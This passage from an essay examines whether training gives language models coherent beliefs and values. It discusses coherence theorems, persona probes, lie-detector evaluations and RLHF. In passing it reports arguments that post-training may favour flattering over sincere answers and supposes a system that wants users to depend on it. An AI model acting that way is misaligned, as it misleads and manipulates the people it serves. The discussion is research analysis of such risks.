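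Goldstein makes the same argument about preferences. If a model's most probable choices form a cycle like Condorcet's, it will pay a small amount for each swap until it is back where it started with less money, which is called a money pump. His argument applies to both beliefs and preferences, so it gives no reason to expect one to be more coherent than the other.

His title includes the word "never", but the argument holds only under some conditions. If the first tipster had a weight of more than one half, the model would follow him on every question and its answers would be coherent. Goldstein replies that predictors will often be more uncertain than that, and that the incoherence gets worse if the model samples its answers, because it may then give one tipster's answer about the grey and another's about the bay. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick and colleagues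 have constructed Dutch books and money pumps against real models.

Incoherent answers do not by themselves show that a system's beliefs are incoherent or divided. In the example, every answer comes from the same three tipsters with the same fixed weights, and the incoherence appears only when the system turns that distribution into a single reply. If you sampled the model many times and averaged its figures, you would get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent because the first two add up to the third. Someone who bets on the model's first reply will lose money, but someone who wants to know what the model has learned about the horses can average many replies.

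Goldstein argues that even if a model has coherent probabilities inside it, these would not be beliefs, because a belief has to guide action together with a desire, and a language model just outputs whatever is probable. He accepts that people's preferences can be circular too. But he argues that people mostly pursue what they want and go wrong because of noise or particular biases, while a model's token probabilities already explain everything it does. This last point is weaker than it seems, since neurons may explain everything that people do. The test should be whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its behaviour.

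In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on nine assistants. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model for three probability estimates and 13 decisions, some of them bets. They then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Prompted answers can therefore be good evidence of something that works like a belief, at least in capable models that have had post-training.

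However, these models answered in much the same role throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the number would stay the same under a different persona. The number also varied within a role. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their final probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to write.

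Goldstein thinks that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, because it can take its earlier answers into account. Each conversation would then have its own agent, which disappears when the conversation ends. Andrews recommends testing a model's coherence within one fixed role, since it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. Both suggestions fit the view that beliefs stay divided, since on that view models are coherent within a context but not between contexts.

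### What the toy world leaves out

The best reply to Andreas's experiment is that his toy world contains nothing for the authors to be right or wrong about. An A-type author lists A propositions, and nothing that happens depends on whether they are true. Once the network has identified the author's type, information about which propositions are true would not improve its predictions.

Real authors share evidence and physical surroundings, so knowing what is true helps to predict even the people who deny it, as with the woman who missed her bus. Suppose a flat-earther flies from Sydney to Santiago. A network needs the real distance between the cities to predict when he will message his wife that he has landed. The usual flat-earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre, puts them more than twice as far apart.

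This reply works only where the facts leave traces in the text. Historians disagree about whether Richard III ordered the murder of his nephews, and hardly anything they write today depends on who is right. The toy encyclopedia may be a fair model of a dispute like that. Consistent with this, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that small networks showed no preference for the correct version when half their training text was correct and the other half was produced by one coherent false rule. Prediction might therefore unify a model's beliefs about flight times but leave its beliefs about Richard III divided.

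The reply also shows only that a network would benefit from storing the truth somewhere. The network could store the truth and still write as the flat-earther by storing his errors as exceptions. Both sides expect the flat-earther to say that the earth is flat, so what the persona says is a poor test, but they disagree about the landing time. If beliefs are fully divided, the model should make the flight last as long as his map implies, and any internal mark of truth should attach to the claims he believes. If there is one shared picture, the plane should land on time, and the mark should stay on the same claims whatever the persona says.

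Andreas's paper contains an example of the second pattern. A GPT-3 model with some post-training continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber and has never seen this before. The model kept Pat's belief separate from the physics of the story. It wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect because there is no air resistance.

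*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. When a new context changes what a model says, it is difficult to tell, even by looking inside the model, whether the context has changed a belief or only led the model to play a role.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to separate what a model says in character from what it believes. They gave the assistant Llama 3.3 70B the personas of ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. They used a probe to measure how strongly the model represented old errors, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, as true. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training on 300 answers in character made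 the model identify itself as the persona 98% of the time, but raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05.

The model's behaviour was consistent with this. When the researchers had it assert one of these errors and then asked whether it was sure, it stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the persona would also have accepted. A real Victorian should defend both about equally, so the difference suggests that modern knowledge still affected how the model played the role. A heavier form of character training raised the probe score by 0.12 and made the model defend the errors 62% of the time, so a persona's beliefs can be more than things it says. However, the model was already an assistant when the experiment began, and its earlier post-training may have taught it to hold on to modern facts.

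The probe may also mislead, because it may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The trained model's score for the old errors was 0.43, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before the training, far above the average falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that many of eight earlier probes fail when a model plays a persona who says false things, because they track features that only correlate with truth. Such failures could come from divided beliefs, but they could equally come from badly trained probes. The same paper describes a new probe that still separates true from false during role-play. If that result holds up, it is evidence against the view that beliefs are fully divided, because a probe can't detect a distinction that the activations don't contain.

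## The view that values become unified as well

On this view, a capable model ends up with one stable ranking of outcomes as well as one picture of the world. A network saves space by storing a bus timetable once for all the writers whose text it predicts, and it could do the same with the preferences they share. Nearly all of them would rather be healthy than ill, and would rather be paid than robbed. The arguments for this view come from data compression, the philosophy of action, and what happens when people let a predictor act.

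### One scale with exceptions

Suppose a network has to represent how 100 personas rank 1,000 outcomes. If it stores a separate value for every outcome and persona, it needs 100,000 numbers. If the personas mostly agree, it can store one shared scale of 1,000 values and, for each persona, only the 20 outcomes on which that persona differs. Each exception takes two numbers, one to identify the outcome and one for its value, so the total is 1,000 + 100 × 20 × 2 = 5,000. The shared scale takes fewer numbers as long as each persona departs from it on fewer than 495 of the 1,000 outcomes, so the argument works even if personas agree on only a little more than half of them.

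This gain in efficiency applies to how the network represents what people want, not to its own preferences. The network could use the shared scale only to predict people, adding the landlord's or the tenant's exceptions depending on which of them it is writing as.

The shared scale could still make a model look as if it had values of its own. With 20 exceptions in 1,000, each persona follows the scale on 98% of outcomes. If the exceptions fall at random and two personas choose between the same two outcomes, there is a 92% chance (0.98⁴) that neither persona has an exception for either outcome, so they choose alike. A model that only imitated the personas would therefore make the same choice in most contexts. Experiments that look for one ranking behind a model's choices, such as *Utility Engineering*, have to allow for this.

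Many shared preferences are about the person who has them. A landlord and a tenant both want more money for themselves. A network can store this once, as "the speaker wants more money", but a rent rise is still good for the landlord and bad for the tenant. Kant quotes a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France, that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. The single entry "the speaker wants Milan" would cover both kings, but they would still go to war over the city.

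### Whether values come free with prediction

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that a network learns human values with little extra effort. He thinks that as a system improves, its good conduct is more likely than its abilities to carry over to new situations. This is the reverse of a common worry about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. His reason is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. A system that is unsure how good an outcome is can also assume that it is bad, but there is no equally simple rule for acting successfully in an uncertain world.

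Millidge's evidence from machine learning concerns reward models, which developers train to predict how people will rate an AI system's answers. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, added to a language model, and it works well with little training effort. This suggests that the language model's activations already contain most of the information that separates good answers from bad ones. He argues that networks pick up values while learning to predict text because values are "computationally simple" and people discuss them constantly.

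If Millidge is right, a network has a compact representation of what people value, as the compression argument predicts, but this doesn't show that the network itself has one set of values. Developers fit the extra layer to a particular group's ratings, and they could presumably use the same activations to fit one layer to landlords' ratings and another to tenants'. Millidge leaves open which values developers should instil, including whether to combine the preferences of many people, and says he doesn't fully understand how to instil them. These questions would matter less if predictive training had already settled a model's values.

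Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that a model's values are still easy to redirect after predictive training. They trained models on synthetic documents about a specification for the model's behavior, then fine-tuned them to behave well. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. If predictive training had left both models with the same firm values, the same fine-tuning would probably have brought out similar values. But the documents may have overwritten an earlier set of values, so the result doesn't rule one out.

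*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, reaches the opposite conclusion to Millidge's. It accepts that the simplest algorithm that fits the training data will contain a good description of the world, because the world is in a sense simple. But it argues that the simplest algorithm that fits post-training probably won't have the goals the trainers intended. If people rate agreeable answers above sincere ones, for example, a sincere system will score lower than a flattering one, and training will favour the flattering one. Millidge could be right about what a network represents even if the essay is right about the goals it pursues.

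### Beliefs about one's own actions

Some philosophers think that consistent plans follow from consistent beliefs. Cognitivists about practical reason, including J. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, hold that intending to do something is at least partly believing that you will do it. Suppose Maya intends to be in Leeds on Friday and believes that she will get there only if she buys a ticket, but doesn't intend to buy one. On the cognitivist account, she believes that she will be in Leeds but doesn't believe that she will buy a ticket. Her plan is defective because she fails to draw an obvious conclusion from her beliefs. If she also intended to spend all of Friday in Cardiff, her beliefs would contradict each other. On this view, a system with coherent beliefs would therefore also have somewhat coherent plans.

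A review of Michael Bratman's book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes cognitivism as the view that the requirements of rationality apply to the beliefs involved in goals and actions, not directly to the goals and actions. Bratman opposes this view, partly because people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose Maya falsely believes that she has decided to buy the ticket, and so believes that she will buy it. Her beliefs fit together, but she still has a goal and no intention of taking the necessary means, so the fault must be in her plan. Bratman also denies that intending to do something always involves believing that you will do it. A cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home without believing that he will, because he knows he is absent-minded.

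*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, which defends a reduction of practical to theoretical reason, acknowledges that the reduction may look unpromising, since weighing up what to do seems quite different from working out what to believe. Even if the reduction succeeds, it gives consistent plans but not a stable ranking of options. The tea drinker could correctly predict all her own choices and still have circular preferences.

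The argument also hardly applies to a network that has only learned to predict other people. The network may predict that Maya will go to Leeds and her brother will stay at home, but these predictions are about two different people and don't constrain any plans the network itself might have.

Another of Velleman's ideas fits language models better. Often a person would do whichever of several things they expected to do, so consistency between expectation and action isn't enough to determine the choice. Velleman suggests that people want to understand what they are doing, and therefore tend to do what makes sense given what they know about themselves. A model that continues a character's speech does something similar when it produces a line that fits the character so far. This would make each persona's conduct consistent, but wouldn't bring different personas into agreement.

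### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, ties preferences to predictions more closely. It treats perception and action as two ways of reducing surprise. The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), the same formula as log loss. The full theory uses an upper bound on surprise, called free energy, and also explains why agents look for information. An animal that predicts it will be warm but is getting cold can revise the prediction or move into the sun. On this theory, wanting warmth means predicting it and acting to make the prediction come true.

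One can turn any utility function U over a finite list of outcomes into a set of predictions:

P(o) = exp U(o) / Σ exp U(o′)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o′. If the animal gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1, its utility for warmth is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Each outcome has one probability, and probabilities can always be put in order, so an agent whose preferences take this form has a single ranking of outcomes.

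But the theory uses "prediction" for two different things. If the animal's expectation of warmth were an ordinary belief, a few cold nights would correct it. It works as a preference only because the animal keeps it despite the evidence and changes its surroundings instead. A language model's predictions are the ordinary kind. During predictive training the text already exists, so if a forum post wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital, the network can't change the post to Canberra. It can lower its loss only by revising its predictions.

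### When a predictor acts

When people use a model to write, its outputs affect what comes next, because each token it produces becomes part of its context. The model treats these tokens as if a person had written them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* why this causes problems. A person's choices are evidence about who they are and what they know. The model updates on its own choices in the same way, even though it sampled them at random and they aren't evidence of either.

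Suppose the context leaves two personas equally likely, a cautious one that picks the safe option 90% of the time and a bold one that picks it 10% of the time. The model's first choice has a 50% chance of being the safe option. If it is, the probability of the cautious persona rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. Each further safe choice multiplies the odds of the cautious persona by nine.

| Safe choices in a row | Probability of the cautious persona | Probability that the next choice is safe |
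|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

A risky choice divides the odds of the cautious persona by nine, so a run can change direction early on. Most runs soon settle, half on the cautious persona and half on the bold one. Two choices from the same run match 82% of the time, while two choices from different runs match only 50% of the time. A reader of one long run would see a speaker with stable preferences, and would have to compare many runs to find two speakers who disagreed.

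Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model takes the expert's place without knowing where the prize is, it opens a box at random. Because the expert's choice was always right, the model then predicts with certainty that the prize will be inside, although the correct probability is still one half.

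The same process may do no harm when it settles a persona's traits. If nothing in a new story determines whether the speaker is cautious, a model that makes her cautious and sticks to it hasn't made a mistake. But the location of the prize doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a model that picks a box and sticks to it can be wrong. A model that updates on its own outputs can therefore give a character steady false beliefs as easily as steady preferences.

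As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own outputs as interventions, which means leaving out of the calculation the factor for how likely each persona was to make the choice. The model can then learn from the results of its choices but not from the fact that it made them. In this example the choices have no results to learn from, so they settle only because the model treats the choices themselves as evidence. With the remedy, the probability of the cautious persona would stay at 0.5 and every choice would remain a coin toss.

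Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who knew the best arm and chose it 60% of the time. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it came to favour a different arm in each of three runs, and only one of these was the best arm. In three runs with the correction, it ended up mostly choosing the best arm. Six runs of twenty rounds are only an illustration, but they show that a model's choices can become consistent within a run and still differ between runs.

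The effect is smaller when the context gives a lot of information about the speaker. If a prompt makes the cautious persona 99% likely from the start, about 99 runs in 100 will settle on it. Those runs make the same choice because of the prompt, and a prompt that pointed to the bold persona would lead to the opposite choice.

### Training on one's own actions

Predictive training on fixed text does not reward a model for making its own conduct predictable. Suppose the people in the training text choose the safe option half the time. A model that gives that option a probability of 50% has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives it 99% has an average loss of 3.3 bits, because the people still choose it only half the time. If you score each model on its own choices instead, the first model's average loss is still 1 bit, but the second's falls to 0.08 bits because it nearly always makes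 the choice it predicts.

Whether training pushes a model towards such predictability depends on the method. If developers sample 100 choices from the first model and train it to predict them, about 50 will be safe, and the model will still give the safe option a probability of about 50%. Ortega and colleagues note that training a model on its own text only confirms its biases. But one batch might by chance contain 55 safe choices, and the next round would then start from about 55%. Over many rounds, the model could drift towards always making the same choice, but chance would determine which one.

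Reinforcement learning scores a model on its actions, so the model can raise its score by acting differently. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li and colleagues found that when RLHF models continued their own text, they gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models. The RLHF models' answers also resembled each other. In 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common phrase of about ten words appeared in 60 on average, and many answers contained the same long phrases in the same order.

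Li and colleagues argue that an agent can't plan a long answer if its later choices are too random, and that successful agents will probably always have to be predictable to themselves. Bratman similarly argues that people form intentions because they need to rely on what they will do later. But models trained with RLHF may repeat phrases simply because raters rewarded them. Repeated phrases are also weak evidence of a stable ranking of outcomes.

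Rewarding results could do more to unify a model's values. If developers reward the same outcome in every context, a model that pursues it in one role and works against it in another will score worse than a model that always pursues it. Competition might also favor unified values if agents with circular preferences lose resources to others.

Even so, a model's values might not settle on the scale most people share. The Goodfire essay argues, as Yudkowsky does, that reality corrects a system's mistaken beliefs but not its goals. Suppose training leaves a system with both a desire to do things that seem nice and a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. If the system reflects on these desires, it might drop either one or combine them into a new trait, depending on the values it already has.

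## Whether coherence theorems run beliefs and goals together

Agents with circular preferences can lose money to anyone who trades with them. This is one of several results, often called coherence theorems, that people cite as reasons to expect a capable system to have both consistent probabilities and consistent preferences. If a single argument established both, it would be hard to see how any training could make a model's beliefs consistent but not its values. Critics reply that people who argue this way take good reasons to expect consistent beliefs and wrongly extend them to goals, although predictive training penalises a network only for errors of prediction. Whether this criticism is fair depends on the theorem, because some theorems concern only beliefs, some concern only preferences, and some derive one from the other.

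### Beliefs without goals

Dutch book arguments, like the one about the three tipsters, assume that an agent's degree of belief in a statement is the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. They also assume that the agent will take any combination of bets at its own prices. Under these assumptions, a trader can guarantee the agent a loss if and only if its prices break the rules of probability.

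Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay on why to expect an AI to use probabilities and utilities, extends this to conditional probabilities. Suppose an agent prices a $1 ticket on rain at 60 cents. It prices a $1 ticket on "the match is cancelled" at 70 cents, with a refund if it doesn't rain, and a $1 ticket on "rain and a cancelled match" at 20 cents. By the rules of probability, the last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A trader can sell the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third. The trader then makes $4 if it doesn't rain and $1 if it does, whether or not the match is cancelled.

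| | Rain tickets | Cancellation tickets | Tickets on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match played | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

The only goal this argument assumes is wanting more money, and its conclusion is only about beliefs. An agent that priced every ticket correctly could still have the tea drinker's circular preferences among drinks.

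The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 how to do without the money too. Suppose someone has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Each credence's error is its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. If it rains, the total error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so they are closer to the truth whether or not it rains, which is called accuracy dominance.

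A diagram with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other shows why this always happens. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs form the straight line between those two points. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the squared distance to both ends by the square of the distance moved, which in the example is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If a pair is coherent, no other pair is closer to the truth in both cases.

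The result doesn't depend on using squared error. Under log loss, if each credence also commits the person to a probability that the statement is false, the total loss in either kind of weather is 2.06 bits for credences of 0.6 and 0.6, and 2 bits for 0.5 and 0.5.

Accuracy is a sort of goal, and the rule against choosing dominated options comes from the theory of choice. But every agent in the argument has this same goal, which ranks only credences. The argument therefore doesn't show whether an agent should prefer high rents to low ones, or even whether its preferences about rents should be consistent.

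Accuracy dominance supports the view that prediction unifies beliefs but not values only if both credences are scored against the same world, so that one statement is false whenever the other is true. In predictive training, they are scored against text. Suppose that in the training text 60% of the replies to "Will it rain?" are "yes", and so are 60% of the replies to "Will it stay dry?", because people like to agree with whoever is asking. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 both times then has an average loss of 0.97 bits per reply, while a model that gives it 0.5 both times has a loss of 1 bit. The first model has the lower loss even though its probabilities for rain and no rain are incoherent, since they add up to 1.2. Even for beliefs, the theorem supports coherence only to the extent that what people write depends on one set of facts, as it does when people who expected a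 dry day later complain about getting wet.

### Preferences, and results that involve both

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and asked when an agent's preferences among lotteries fit a utility function. They proved that an agent chooses as if to maximise its expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
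- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, and sets the utility of tea at 1 and of juice at 0. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed coffee and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of juice, then coffee has a utility of 0.7. If an agent breaks an axiom, the theorem implies only that no utility function fits its choices, not that the agent loses anything.

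Money pumps are meant to show what is wrong with breaking the axioms. The simplest one exploits cyclic preferences. Yudkowsky adapts another from the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m). The second requires 0.45 u($5m) > 0.5 u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

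The gambles with the lower chances are equivalent to tossing a coin and offering the other pair only if it comes up tails. Imagine a switch set to the $1 million gamble and a coin that someone will toss in a minute. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up tails, you now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back.

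The money pump works only if you care only about the money and don't plan ahead. If you had foreseen the second payment, you could have refused to make the first.

Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, which have different outcomes in different states of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. For example, someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. This inference depends on Savage's assumption that £10 is worth the same to them in any weather.

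Abraham Wald's complete class theorem takes utilities as given and derives probabilities. Suppose that taking an umbrella is worth 8 to you if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, leaving it at home is worth 2 and 10, and wearing a hat is worth 4 and 6. Neither other option beats the hat in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, averaging 5 if it rains and 7 if it doesn't. The hat is also the only option that is never best, whatever the probability of rain. In general, any policy that isn't dominated in this way maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. Because the theorem assumes the utilities, it can't explain why an agent should have consistent ones.

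### Which steps the charge hits

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts with preferences, first circular ones among pizzas. Yudkowsky then imagines that Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. These trades follow no consistent exchange rate, and they leave her with five apples and an orange, which is worse than what she started with. He also argues that a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible must behave as if each life had the same price, because otherwise he could save more lives by moving money around.

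The charge doesn't apply to these steps, because Yudkowsky doesn't infer anything about goals from an argument about beliefs. He openly assumes that Alice wants more fruit and that the administrator wants to save lives.

Coherence arguments about probabilities use goals to find faults in beliefs, which is the reverse of the inference that critics object to. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They will give up an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. However the coin lands, they end up with 0.8 apples instead of one. Since they prefer more apples to fewer, this loss reveals the fault in their beliefs.

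Their criticism of Yudkowsky's conclusion is stronger. He writes that a large family of theorems all point to expected utility, and names Wald's theorem and Cox's theorem as examples. Richard Cox proved that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions must behave like probabilities. His theorem doesn't involve preferences, so it gives no reason to expect a utility function. An agent that met all of Cox's conditions might want nothing at all. Someone who counts the theorem as support for both halves of what Yudkowsky calls "a package deal" is therefore applying an argument about beliefs to goals.

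The charge is strongest against the claim that training will make an agent consistent. Although inconsistency harms an agent, a given kind of training won't necessarily remove it, because the harm has to affect the training. Yudkowsky makes much the same point in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that reality corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals. So the charge isn't a fair summary of his position, though it applies to anyone who reads the essay as a forecast that a good predictor will have one stable set of preferences.

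### Inferring beliefs and values from choices

Defenders of the package deal can reply that beliefs and values are impossible to separate in practice, because an agent's choices depend on both. Suppose an agent will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. It stands to gain 50 cents if it rains and to lose 50 cents if it doesn't. If p is its probability of rain, and money is worth r to it in rain and d in dry weather, then it is indifferent at this price when

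p × r = (1 − p) × d

If money is worth the same whatever the weather, p must be 0.5. But p = 0.25 fits equally well if money is worth three times as much in rain, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. This might be true of an ice-cream seller, who earns little on wet days and so needs the money more. Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when the value of money varies with circumstances in this way.

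Savage's assumption rules out the ice-cream seller. But even if an agent's choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms and fit a belief that rain is 50% likely, one can also describe the agent as thinking rain is 25% likely and caring three times as much about everything that happens in rain. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so no choice could show which is right.

The decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker makes the problem more general. Jeffrey didn't separate states, acts and outcomes. In his theory, an agent gives every proposition both a probability P and a desirability V, including propositions about what it will do. The desirability of "it rains" is the average desirability of all the ways in which it might rain, weighted by their probabilities. *Policy Alignment*, a web forum post, uses the name "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation" for a way of mixing probability and utility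 into each other without changing any of the agent's decisions. If the scale for desirability gives a certainty a value of zero and everything else a value above −1, one such change is

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + V(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + V(X))

Since V/(1 + V) increases with V, the new desirabilities rank propositions in the same order as the old ones. They are also still probability-weighted averages, now using the new probabilities. For example, the two agents in this table have the same preferences.

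| | Probability (agent 1) | Desirability (agent 1) | Probability (agent 2) | Desirability (agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Dry | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.75 | +0.33 |

Two agents can have the same preferences even if one thinks rain is as likely as not and mildly dislikes it, while the other thinks rain is unlikely but dislikes it more. In Savage's theory, you could tell them apart by stipulating that outcomes are worth the same in every state. Jeffrey's theory has no such stipulation, so you may not be able to tell from an agent's complete set of preferences even which of two events it considers more likely. The ambiguity disappears only if the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then multiplying its probabilities by 1 + V, where V is desirability, or by any similar factor, would make some of them negative.

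*Policy Alignment* describes the further problem that people make mistakes. An observer can reconcile any choices with any values by assuming the right kind of irrationality, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't seem to help.

All this makes it harder to show from a model's choices alone that its beliefs are coherent and its values are not. But it only limits what an observer can infer, and training could still change a model's beliefs without changing its values, or the reverse.

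### Identifying beliefs by other means

An observer who can look beyond an agent's choices may be able to separate its beliefs from its goals. In predictive training, developers set the stakes. A bit of loss counts the same in a passage about a wet day as in one about a dry day, so a network can't gain by understating the chance of rain and making up for it elsewhere. Its output probabilities directly record what it expects, so observers don't have to infer its expectations from bets. But these are expectations about text, and a model that expects people to agree with any question will still give "yes" a probability of 0.6 both times.

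Comparing an agent's bets with the facts can help researchers work out what it believes about the world. Suppose it rains on half of the days like this one, and the agent's bets fit two interpretations. In the first, the agent gives rain a probability of 0.5, which is accurate. In the second, it gives rain a probability of 0.25, which is wrong, and values money more when it rains by exactly enough to cancel the error. The first interpretation is simpler and more plausible, especially if the same approach holds up across thousands of subjects. But this method assumes that the agent is mostly right, so it is least reliable on questions the agent gets wrong, which is where researchers most want to use it.

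Researchers can also look inside a network. Suppose a probe finds an internal quantity that seems to represent the probability of rain, and researchers increase it. If the quantity is a belief about rain, the model should offer more for the ticket and also predict more puddles and longer queues for taxis. If it represents how much money matters in the rain, the offers should change but the predictions about puddles should not. The experiment wouldn't settle every case, because a network may not store either one as a separate quantity, and researchers have to assume that the model's predictions reflect its beliefs. Still, two descriptions that fit the same choices can imply different mechanisms.

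Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes a similar point about preferences in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other have their way. Both cars are stationary, but the difference between the couples will probably affect where the cars are in an hour.

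If a model's beliefs can be identified in these ways, it makes sense to ask whether they are coherent without first settling what its preferences are. The defence shows that choices are poor evidence for coherent beliefs without coherent preferences, or the reverse, but it doesn't show that a model must have both or neither.

### Whether there are any coherence theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are no coherence theorems in the sense that matters for predictions about AI. He means that nobody has proved that agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't concern dominated strategies, Dutch books restrict only beliefs, and Wald's theorem presupposes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations aren't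 strictly theorems, and calls them intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences. A utility function would have to assign the two options either equal numbers, which would mean indifference, or unequal numbers, which would mean a preference.

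A trader could try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You end up a dollar poorer, though you had no objection to either trade. But your preferences didn't require you to make both. Thornley points out that you can protect yourself by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you had swapped away the egg and the dollar, you would refuse to take back the egg alone. If you know what trades are coming, can plan ahead, and have transitive strict preferences, this policy never requires you to act against a preference.

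Incomplete preferences are a natural way for several personas to share control of an agent. For example, a landlord and a tenant would both prefer a sound roof to a leaking one, but disagree about the rent. An agent that preferred one option to another only when both of them did would lack a preference wherever they disagreed, but it would lose nothing as a result if it followed Thornley's policy. Similarly, an idealised market leaves no opportunities for a guaranteed profit, but in general no single utility function describes its behaviour, because the traders want different things.

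The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so a language model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can't apply it across conversations. Someone could offer the model one trade in each of two conversations and keep the dollar.

Critics reply that every theorem has assumptions, and that English summaries always leave some out. They add that a modest coherence theorem is easy to prove. If an agent will pay to move from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, it ends up back at A with less money, so an agent that nobody can money-pump has no such cycles. Thornley accepts this but replies that ruling out cycles isn't enough for a complete ranking, and that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what coherence arguments were supposed to establish. Both sides agree about what follows from Wald's theorem and disagree mostly about how misleading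 it was to leave the assumptions out.

Thornley's objection matters more for predictive training than it may seem. The view that values become unified requires a single preference ranking across all contexts, but even an agent that trades can avoid guaranteed losses without one.

### When any behaviour is coherent

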